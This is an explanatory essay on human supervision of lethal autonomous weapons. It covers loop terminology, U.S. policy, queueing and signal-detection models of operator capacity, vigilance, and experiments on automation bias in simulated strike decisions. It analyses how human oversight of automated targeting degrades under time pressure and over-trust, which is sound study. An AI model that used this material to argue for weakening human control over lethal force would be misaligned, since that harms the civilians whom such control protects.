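# How well people can supervise lethal autonomous weapons

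## What a person supervising an autonomous weapon has to do

A lethal autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Examples include guns on warships that fire at incoming missiles, and some small drones that circle over a battlefield and dive on whatever matches a description in their software. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the talks will run through 2028 and that governments have not yet decided on binding rules.

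The states at those talks broadly agree that people must keep some control over these weapons, however autonomous they become, according to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Control can take many forms, but the most familiar is a person at a screen who watches the weapon and can stop it. How much protection that person offers depends on what the job involves.

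### The terms

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012, sets American policy on these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Engaging a target means attacking it, and a machine selects one by matching sensor readings against a target description that people supplied beforehand. The 2012 edition said "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new edition drops "human" but still defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

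Most writers sort weapons by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon attacks only after that person approves. The crew of a remotely piloted strike drone such as the American Reaper are in the loop because they watch video from the aircraft, choose the target and release the missile.

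A person is *on the loop* if the weapon will attack unless that person stops it. The standard example is an air-defence battery in automatic mode. Its computer picks out incoming missiles, assigns interceptors to them and fires, while an operator at a console can halt the launch. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles at close range, is a similar but smaller system. The legal scholar Heller cites it in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* as an autonomous weapon that armed forces have long used for defence.

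When people are *out of the loop*, nobody approves an individual attack or can stop it. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target to dive into. If it searches an area alone, people are out of the loop. Heller's example is Russia's Lancet, though he adds that it is unclear whether anyone has used it fully autonomously, since a person normally supervises it. It is hard for an outside observer to tell from the wreckage whether a person approved the attack.

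The labels fit the official definition badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, uses "autonomous" to mean out of the loop and contrasts it with supervised weapons. The directive's definition is wider and includes weapons that an operator can override. The *Defense Primer* reports that senior American officials have not publicly confirmed developing any lethal autonomous weapon. This makes sense only under the narrow definition, because the Phalanx, which meets the wider one, has been at sea for decades. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. The wider definition is the useful one for questions about supervision, because a weapon that is autonomous in the narrow sense has no supervisor.

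The *operator* is the person who approves, monitors or can stop an autonomous weapon's attacks while it is in use. The *controller* is the person or body that decides what the weapon is used for, which may be a commander, a government or whoever has seized command. In a small unit, one officer may be both. Heller argues that even a weapon with no operator carries out a human decision to kill, made by whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack.

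### One engagement, from detection to impact

Soldiers call the sequence of actions that ends in an attack a "kill chain" or "detect-to-engage" sequence. According to CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, this sequence includes acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting a human operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon onto the target. The American military eventually fielded weapons that perform all of these functions without help. The operator of such a weapon has to complete a parallel sequence in the time the weapon takes to complete its own.

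Suppose a battery of interceptor missiles guards an airfield in automatic mode, with one operator at the console. The radar detects an object 25 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres a second, so the object will arrive in 100 seconds. (These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) The computer needs 20 seconds to turn the radar returns into a steady track, classify it as a hostile missile and alert the operator that it will fire. The battery must launch within 60 seconds of detection to hit the object at a safe distance.

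The operator first has to notice that a new track has appeared and that the computer has marked it for attack. This may be the first such mark in weeks on a quiet night, or one of thirty during a raid.

Next the operator has to **identify** the object, which means deciding whether the computer's label is right. The computer bases the label on information such as the object's speed, height and course, and whether it answers a radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. Much of what the operator sees on the screen comes from the same sensors, so checking the screen is a weak test of the label. Getting independent evidence, perhaps from a flight schedule or a call to a neighbouring unit, takes time.

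The supervisor then has to **judge whether the attack would be lawful**. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. The judgement takes no time when the target is a missile over open country. It is harder if the object might be an aircraft with people aboard, or if the wreckage would fall on a town. Critics are least willing to leave this step to software. Anews reports that before the latest Geneva conference, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines can make such assessments.

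The operator must now **approve or veto** the attack. The *veto window* is the time between the system announcing an attack and the last moment a person can stop it. If the interceptor can't be recalled, the window here runs from the twentieth second to the sixtieth. The operator has to notice, identify and judge the object within those forty seconds, as well as press the button. If three objects arrive together, the operator has about thirteen seconds for each.

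If an operator in the loop, who must approve the launch, freezes or is looking elsewhere, the battery does not fire and the missile may get through to the airfield. If an operator on the loop, who monitors and can stop the launch, has the same lapse, the battery fires. Moving from approving to monitoring therefore changes who is endangered by an operator's lapse, from the people the battery protects to whoever is inside a misidentified object.

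After launch, the operator may still be able to **abort** if the interceptor accepts a command to break off or destroy itself in flight. This lengthens the veto window, but the operator has to keep watching the track for longer to be able to act on a correction from the neighbouring unit. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that they can abort after launch. The Congressional Research Service classes certain "fire and forget" missiles as in-the-loop because a person picked the target before launch.

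The operator does all of this through the console. Puscas describes this interface as the physical link between operator and weapon, which lets people monitor the system and override or deactivate it. The American directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console could meet all of these sensible requirements and still leave its operator only thirteen seconds to act.

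The drone crew has the same tasks, but the weapon doesn't fire until the crew decides, so they can often look for longer. That advantage shrinks as software does more of the looking. Puscas notes that a system is not autonomous as such if it uses machine learning to find a target and then shows it to a person who decides whether to fire. The person is in the loop, but they are approving a machine's suggestion.

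The operator of the loitering munition does everything before launch. Puscas describes three kinds of control over autonomous weapons: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it is used; and human interaction during use. Only the first two apply once the munition is searching alone. The operator judges a target description and a search area, and may not know which object the munition will strike or when. If a bus full of civilians stops beside a matching vehicle an hour after launch, no one supervising the weapon will see it.

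### Why armed forces move people from approving to monitoring

Speed is the reason officials give most readily for giving AI a larger role. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The new text describes humans initiating actions today and, in the future, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems in the doctrine.

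People have long argued that air defence needs autonomous weapons because attacks come too fast for human operators, and the rules already reflect this argument. The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before anyone develops it, and again before anyone fields it. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than the defence can easily handle. The exemption covers weapons that target objects, not people, but it applies where the supervisor has the least time per target.

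Radio jamming adds to the pressure for autonomy, because a remote operator needs a working link to approve an attack. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon must either abandon the attack or continue without approval. Under the now superseded 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, an unmanned craft with semi-autonomous weapons that lost contact could not select new targets that no authorised person had chosen. That rule is prudent, but it lets an enemy with a good jammer stop the attack. The Congressional Research Service names operation without reliable communications as the expected benefit of lethal autonomy. A veto also needs a link, though a connection too poor for video may still carry a short "stop" command. Monitoring then offers a compromise between approving each attack and having no control. If jamming is complete, an operator on the loop can no longer intervene,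 even if that is still their official role.

The remaining pressure is a shortage of operators. If every drone needs its own pilot, the number of trained pilots limits how many drones can fly at once. A force that can buy drones faster than it can train pilots will want each person to supervise several. That person cannot steer every drone or study every target, and so ends up dealing with exceptions.

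### Hazards of watching a machine that is usually right

*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or missing what the machine did not flag. An operator at the airfield would show it by accepting the label "missile" even after hearing an airline pilot on the radio.

*Complacency* is lax checking of a machine that has a good record. It sets in before any particular mistake, when an operator who has seen five hundred correct labels stops checking the next one.

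Puscas classes such problems as over-trust, warns equally about under-trust, and expects machine learning to make both worse. Under-trust also harms people, because an operator who vetoes sound engagements leaves the airfield undefended.

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power to be responsible for each use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and Liu and Xu report in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that it still has no universally accepted definition. One influential account, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, requires that the process leading to an attack respond to reasons for and against it, and that the person who answers for the attack take responsibility for that process.

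American policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this does not require a human in the loop. A person can satisfy it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

### Two questions

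Can the operator do the job reliably? If the weapon and the operator both work as designed, who decides what they are used for?

Public argument often concerns only reliability. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current systems were not reliable enough, but acknowledged that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Better technology would remove that objection, but not the question of what purposes the weapons serve. The American directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and a weapon can meet that requirement while carrying out a criminal order. The directive separately requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to follow the law of war, but that duty is effective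 only if they comply or somebody else enforces it.

Willingness to disobey an order is a different quality from skill at spotting when a computer has mislabelled an aircraft, and a test of how well people read radar screens does not measure it. Suppose an elected government has ordered the airfield battery in the earlier example to fire only on missiles, and an operator six hours into a shift lets the computer shoot down an airliner that it has mislabelled. A clearer display or a second person at the console might have saved the passengers. Now suppose a group of officers has seized power overnight and ordered the battery to shoot down any aircraft leaving the country. When the same airliner takes off, the computer labels it correctly, the operator confirms the label, and the interceptor hits. In this case a clearer display only makes the killing more certain. The operator might refuse to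 take part, and that might save the aircraft.

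## Models of how much one person can check

An operator who is willing to stop a bad attack may still lack the time or the evidence to do it. Models of the time shortage come from robotics and the study of queues, and models of the evidence shortage come largely from psychologists who tested how well people notice faint or rare signals. Worked examples with invented numbers can show how the quantities interact, but they cannot determine how many drones to give a real operator.

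### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of units one operator can manage before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to put it right. Suppose, as an illustration, that a drone can fly for 100 seconds before it needs 25 seconds of help. It takes up 25 seconds in every 125, or a fifth of the operator's time, so one person can look after five:

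fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 100 ÷ 25 + 1 = 5

The added one is the drone the operator is helping while the other four fly alone. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applied the same idea to teams of robots that work independently of one another.

The answer of five holds only if the drones need help strictly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so a drone that needs help while the operator is busy has to wait. It also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Both delays lengthen each interaction:

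fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 25 seconds of waiting per interaction, the predicted capacity in the example is 100 ÷ 50 + 1 = 3. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits from a simulated strike mission with twelve participants, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, mostly because of problems that operators had not noticed.

Three robots is still an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. An operator supervising the maximum number also has no time to help a robot before it gets into trouble. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated an operator who could use spare time this way, and the team performed best when about half of the operator's capacity was free. The exact share depends on their assumptions,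 but the result is a good reason not to treat maximum fan-out as a staffing target.

Neglect time can also be misleading when applied to weapons. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that drives quickly towards its goal and into a dead end, and so scores well until it has to back out. If performance were measured by speed of attack, a drone diving at a misidentified bus would also score well, and its neglect time would look long because its score would give the operator no reason to intervene. A fan-out figure based on keeping drones flying and attacking is therefore poor evidence of how many attacks a person can check.

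### Waiting for a decision

Fan-out is based on averages, so it doesn't account for moments when several weapons need a decision at once. Queueing theory covers those moments. In its simplest model, M/M/1, requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order.

Suppose four units each ask for a decision every 120 seconds on average, and each review takes 20 seconds on average. A request arrives every 30 seconds, so the operator is busy two thirds of the time. That sounds comfortable. Yet the mean time from a request to a finished review is

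1 ÷ (1/20 − 1/30) = 60 seconds.

The model also gives the share of reviews that take longer than any chosen time. If the veto window is 30 seconds, the share that finish too late is e^(−30/60), or about 61%. The same illustration with other numbers of units looks like this:

| Units | Operator busy | Mean time to a finished review | Reviews finished after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 24 s | 29% |
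| 2 | 33% | 30 s | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 40 s | 47% |
| 4 | 67% | 60 s | 61% |
| 5 | 83% | 120 s | 78% |

An operator of four units is idle a third of the time. A manager who saw this might add a fifth unit, but the mean time to handle a request, including the wait, would double. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With ten units, 300 requests arrive in an hour and the operator can finish only 180, so the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

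These results depend on strong assumptions. Requests arrive independently. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The operator takes requests in order, never rests, and finishes every review even after the request's veto window has closed. A unit keeps making new requests at the same rate while an earlier request waits.

Different assumptions can give better results. If every review takes exactly 20 seconds, the mean for four units drops to 40 seconds, though 53% still finish late. A weapon that needs approval may also hold its fire and make no further requests until it gets an answer. If all four units do this, the mean is about 31 seconds and 39% of reviews take longer than 30 seconds. An operator on the loop could instead drop each request the moment its window closes. About 34% of attacks would then go ahead without a finished review, rising to 51%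 with ten units. The 61% figure is therefore at the pessimistic end, but in every version with four units, at least a third of reviews finish late or not at all.

### Telling wrong targets from valid ones

An operator must reach the right answer as well as finish the review in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. Signal detection theory is a way to measure the first two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

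In one model, each target the machine nominates looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Wrong nominations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because a bus and a missile launcher can look alike. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two groups' averages, relative to the spread within each group. The *threshold* is how suspicious a nomination has to look before the operator vetoes it. A sharper image raises sensitivity, while a reprimand for blocking a valid attack raises the threshold without changing sensitivity.

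If an operator reviews 1,000 nominated targets, of which 100 are wrong, and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the valid ones, the operator stops 60 wrong strikes and 45 valid attacks, and 40 wrong strikes go ahead. If the operator's evidence that a target is wrong has a bell-shaped spread of equal width for both groups, these rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.9. With that sensitivity, the operator could catch 90 of the wrong targets by lowering the threshold for rejection, but would then reject about 27% of the valid ones, or some 240 attacks, which few commanders would accept.

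If haste cuts the share of wrong strikes the operator catches to 20%, 80 wrong strikes remain. The operator may be seeing less in each image, in which case about 45 valid attacks still get blocked. Or the operator may see just as well but have become reluctant to intervene, in which case that number falls to about three. A better display might help in the first case but would do little in the second, because the operator already has the evidence and isn't acting on it.

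The threshold matters more as the machine improves. Suppose only 1% of the targets are wrong and the operator is as good as before. Of 1,000 targets, ten are now wrong, and the operator catches six of them but also rejects 5% of the 990 valid ones, or about 50. About nine in ten vetoes now stop a valid attack, compared with fewer than half when 10% of the targets were wrong.

An operator in this position will learn that overruling the machine is usually a mistake, and a commander who reads the log will agree. The vetoes in this example still do more good than harm if a wrong strike is at least eight or nine times as bad as a lost valid attack. That is easy to believe when the valid target is a parked lorry that can be attacked tomorrow, but much less obvious when it is a missile heading for a barracks.

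Laboratory work suggests that people report targets less readily when targets are rare. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, describes a 1969 experiment in which between 2% and 36% of the displays contained a target. When targets were rarer, people reported fewer of the real ones and also made fewer false reports. If the operator makes the same shift and catches only 20% of the wrong targets, with sensitivity unchanged, the operator stops two wrong strikes and about three valid attacks. The operator's record looks much better because two in five vetoes are right instead of one in ten, but eight wrong strikes get through instead of four.

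All of this arithmetic takes the controller's idea of a wrong target as given.

### The price of a quick look

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In one simple model, each second of looking adds an equal and independent piece of evidence, so sensitivity grows with the square root of the time, and a person given a quarter of the time has half the sensitivity.

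Suppose the operator with four units catches 60% of wrong targets when a review averages 20 seconds, and always rejects 5% of valid ones. Shorter reviews clear the queue but reveal less:

| Average review | Finished within 30 s | Wrong targets caught when the review is in time | Wrong attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 39% | 60% | 24% |
| 10 s | 86% | 38% | 33% |
| 5 s | 99% | 24% | 24% |

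(The last column multiplies the two before it, which assumes that late reviews are no more likely than others to involve a wrong target.) An operator who spends five seconds on each target answers nearly every request in time and would look excellent on a report of response times, but stops no more wrong attacks than one who gets to most requests too late. Spending ten seconds on each target stops more wrong attacks than either, though no review time stops half of them with these numbers.

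The square-root rule probably overestimates how well someone can check an unfamiliar situation in a quick look. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) notes that operators who ran an industrial process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to act quickly without that preparation can use only minimal information. A weapon operator may spend the first few seconds of a review working out where the drone is and what it was sent to do, before learning anything about the target.

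### Long watches

People also miss more signals as a quiet shift goes on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a U.S. National Research Council chapter that applies research on this problem to tank crews, describes how it affected trained British radar observers during the Second World War. On flights over the Bay of Biscay, they missed more and more signs of German submarines as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

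This fall in the detection of rare events is called the *vigilance decrement*. Later experiments found that it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and could begin within the first few minutes of a demanding task. Its size varies: in three laboratory curves reproduced in *The vigilance decrement*, detection started at between about 67% and 85% of signals and fell by roughly ten to twenty percentage points over watches of 80 minutes or more. A loss of that size would matter to the airfield operator, but haste is the bigger problem in the worked example.

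An alarm can alert the operator when a target appears. An alarm for a wrong label is much harder to build, because a computer that could detect the error would presumably have chosen another label. The operator therefore has to catch these rare errors unaided.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different task, found a loss of sensitivity. The National Research Council chapter mostly accepts the first explanation and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy load on memory. Researchers have since noted that when false reports are already close to zero, a stricter threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity in the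 statistics. A 2022 reanalysis of a large experiment found little sign of falling sensitivity and attributed part of the decline to lapses in attention.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Breaks are easy to arrange if there are enough operators, but feedback is much harder to give in a war because an operator may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether a label was right.

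Performance does not always decline over a long watch. In experiments with between 6 and 36 sources of signals, the decline was small or absent over several hours, though people still missed many signals. When another researcher asked people to watch three displays at once, they got worse from the first signal onward. The chapter describes the effect of complexity as perplexing, so it would be unwise to assume that more screens will either tire operators or keep them alert.

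### Why better machines get worse monitors

Bainbridge describes ironies that arise when engineers automate a process and assign a person to watch it. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That includes rare emergencies, the hardest part of the job, which the operator meets with less practice than someone who runs the process by hand every day. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

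Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in the checking itself. A plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, weighing more factors faster and more precisely. She called checking those decisions "an impossible task" because the operator can't follow the computer's rules in real time and can at best ask whether the result seems acceptable.

The operator of an air-defence battery can't recompute a radar classification in 20 seconds, but might well notice that a supposed missile is following an airline route. That requires knowing the area, the flight timetable and how the radar tends to fail. Operators build up this knowledge by doing the job, most of which is now automated.

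The operator also grows complacent, as Bainbridge expected of anyone monitoring a machine that has long worked well. She added that after about half an hour, nobody can effectively monitor a display on which little happens. Mackworth's 10% decline suggests that she overstated the effect but was right about its direction. These effects compound. As a machine improves, its operator sees fewer errors, gets less practice at recognising them, has less reason to look for them, and learns that most vetoes are mistakes.

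Wrong strikes can fall even when the operator catches a smaller share of the machine's errors, if the machine makes few enough of them. In the worked example, a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, with an operator who catches 60% of its errors, makes 40 wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the operator catches 20% of its errors, the total is eight, and it would be ten if the operator caught none.

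The machine may suddenly get worse, perhaps because the enemy has learned to deceive it by imitation or because the weapon has moved to a place its designers did not test. If the error rate returns to 10% while the operator still catches only 20% of errors, 80 of every 1,000 proposed strikes will be wrong and go ahead. The operator was mainly useful for catching this kind of failure, but has become worse at it during the years when the machine made few errors.

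Bainbridge doubted some of the obvious ways to keep operators alert. An operator who has to write down readings every hour can do so without noticing the values, and adding artificial failures may teach operators to distrust the machine. She preferred regular practice, by hand or on a simulator, and thought the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

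### What the models leave out

The queueing example assumes that requests arrive independently, but an enemy raid makes them arrive together. If four units send requests at the same moment and each review takes 20 seconds, the operator finishes the reviews after 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds. Only the first is finished within a 30-second window, and an idle hour afterward does not make up for the three that were late.

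Grouped control saves the operator time. Whetten and colleagues mention swarms and "playbook" control, in which a person selects a plan for several robots to carry out together. Forty drones in four groups of ten might send the operator no more requests than four single drones would. But each decision covers ten weapons, so a mistaken approval can do ten times the damage.

Working in teams can also help. If two operators share one queue from eight units, the mean time to a finished review is 36 seconds, compared with 60 seconds when each handles four units alone. The 36-second figure leaves out the time the operators spend talking to each other. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% penalty for communication.

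The machine's and the operator's errors can be correlated, just as requests can. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines this problem in AI systems that write and check software, but the algebra applies to any machine and its checker. Multiplying the machine's error rate by the checker's miss rate gives the correct rate of uncaught errors only if the two do not tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose half of 1,000 nominations come from clear images and half from murky ones. The machine is wrong on 2% of the clear images and 18% of the murky ones, while the operator misses 20% of the errors in clear images and 60% in murky ones. Multiplying the average error rate of 10% by the average miss rate of 40% predicts 40 wrong strikes. The actual number is 56, because most of the machine's errors are in the images that the operator also finds hard. The same operator would catch 60% of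 the errors in a test with equal numbers of clear and murky errors, but only 44% in service.

The models also reduce the operator to a filter with a speed and an error rate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects to treating variation in how people work as a defect to remove, and argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variation. For example, an operator might distrust a label without being able to say why, and telephone the control tower. She would be working slowly, inconsistently and out of sequence, but her call could save an airliner. The queueing model includes only the longer wait her call causes for everyone else.

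## Experiments on a single decision to fire

The worked examples assumed that an operator catches 60% of a machine's mistakes. Psychologists measure such rates by showing a person one target at a time, along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often the person follows the wrong advice. The experimenters choose which advice is wrong, so they know when the person should have rejected it.

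In most of these experiments, nothing happens until the participant answers, so they simulate an operator in the loop better than one on the loop.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to act as drone operators and tell enemies from civilians. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images of possible destinations for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to launch a missile. The experimenters had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children. They set no deadline, and the image stayed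 on the screen for as long as the participant wanted to think.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. They did not know that its answers were random and that it would disagree with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their identification 58.3% of the time. The 423 participants in a second, online experiment changed theirs 67.3% of the time. Almost nobody changed an answer that the robot had agreed with. Decisions about whether to fire the missile followed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

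The laboratory group's first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 41.3%. Ignoring the robot would have kept accuracy at its initial level, while always switching to its answer would have lowered accuracy to about 28% in the laboratory and 35% online.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but giving in to an adviser can be reasonable. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time, believes that the robot is right 85% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the robot is

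(0.85 × 0.28) ÷ (0.85 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.72) ≈ 69%.

On these assumptions, it makes sense for people to switch whenever the adviser seems more accurate than they are. The online participants thought the robot was better at the task, rating its ability 3.78 on average on a five-point scale and their own 2.85. Their mistake was in these ratings. They had little evidence for them beyond the robot's manner, and the experimenters gave no feedback that might have corrected them.

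Participants gave in more readily when they were less sure of their first answer. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who switched. People were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid on a screen and in 65.1% of those with a motionless machine with a text box.

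The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people defer to machines more than they would to a colleague. The task was also unusual because the symbol had disappeared, leaving the participant nothing to check. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military target identification, and they recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise.

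### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

In a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants could check the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds to answer, and some of these features were partly or wholly hidden.

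After giving an initial answer, participants usually received advice and could keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Half of the advice was wrong, regardless of how its source was described. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

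People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate is hard to interpret because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing does no worse on average by taking advice, even if the advice turns out to be random. For many participants, the switching rate probably measured openness to advice more than automation bias.

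In the experiment's best-known result, the predicted chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background by combining factual knowledge, familiarity from the news or friends, and practical experience such as programming. They connect the result with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

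The curve counts switches to both right and wrong answers, so a low rate among people with the most AI background could mean good judgement or stubbornness. Some evidence points to good judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the sample included few experts, as only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experimenters also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so some other difference between these people may explain the curve.

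When the adviser was described as well tested, participants changed their decisions most often on a human's advice. They changed them more often on the algorithm's advice only when the adviser was described as still in testing, so they did not simply prefer machines.

### Advice that is usually right

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) tested aids that were right more often than not. This is more realistic than testing an adviser that is wrong half the time, which no army would knowingly buy. Participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. When an aid failed, people did worse if it had been recommending actions than if it had only organised information. This difference appeared when the aid was usually reliable,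 which fits the idea that people had stopped working out the answer for themselves.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with random advice may therefore understate how readily an operator would follow a machine with a good record. However, Holbrook's participants never learned how often their adviser was wrong, so they had no reason to treat it as a machine that fails half the time.

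Telling people how reliable a machine is can help them decide when to shoot. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated an aid that labels a figure "friend" or "unknown" for a soldier. An unknown figure may be an enemy or a friend whom the aid has failed to recognise. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their threshold for shooting more appropriately than those who had to work it out, though the information did not help them see the figure more clearly.

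A reliability figure is useful only while it remains true. In the aircraft experiment, the words "extensive testing and training" made people more likely to switch, even though the advice was no better than chance. An exact percentage on an operator's console could mislead in the same way if it was measured last year and the enemy has since changed tactics.

### Failing to hold fire

People can also take wrong shots without being given bad advice. Someone who has fired at ten valid targets may fire at the eleventh before noticing that it is different. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) reports that people who had difficulty stopping a response already under way were more likely to shoot civilians in a simulation. A tendency to fire impulsively did not predict these errors. Practice at stopping responses reduced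 the number of simulated civilians people shot.

Researchers can create an urge to shoot by making shooting the habitual response. *Heart rate of fire* describes a simulation designed to do this with a high proportion of hostile people. Of its 32 video scenarios, 21 called for shooting, seven called for holding fire and four involved people whose hostility changed.

Mistakes are common in live exercises too. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person*, 24 people faced role players before taking a course in close combat. All 24 shot the armed attacker. Six shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two shot one who was passive.

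*A Reasonable Officer* reports a similar exercise for police, with about 122 participants. Fourteen shot a man who was holding a knife and threatening to harm himself. Later in the scenario, after the man had been shot, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone, pointed it at the officer and said he was recording. Twenty-five officers shot the bystander. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links correct decisions to where people look. In one of those studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increased their attention to the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%.

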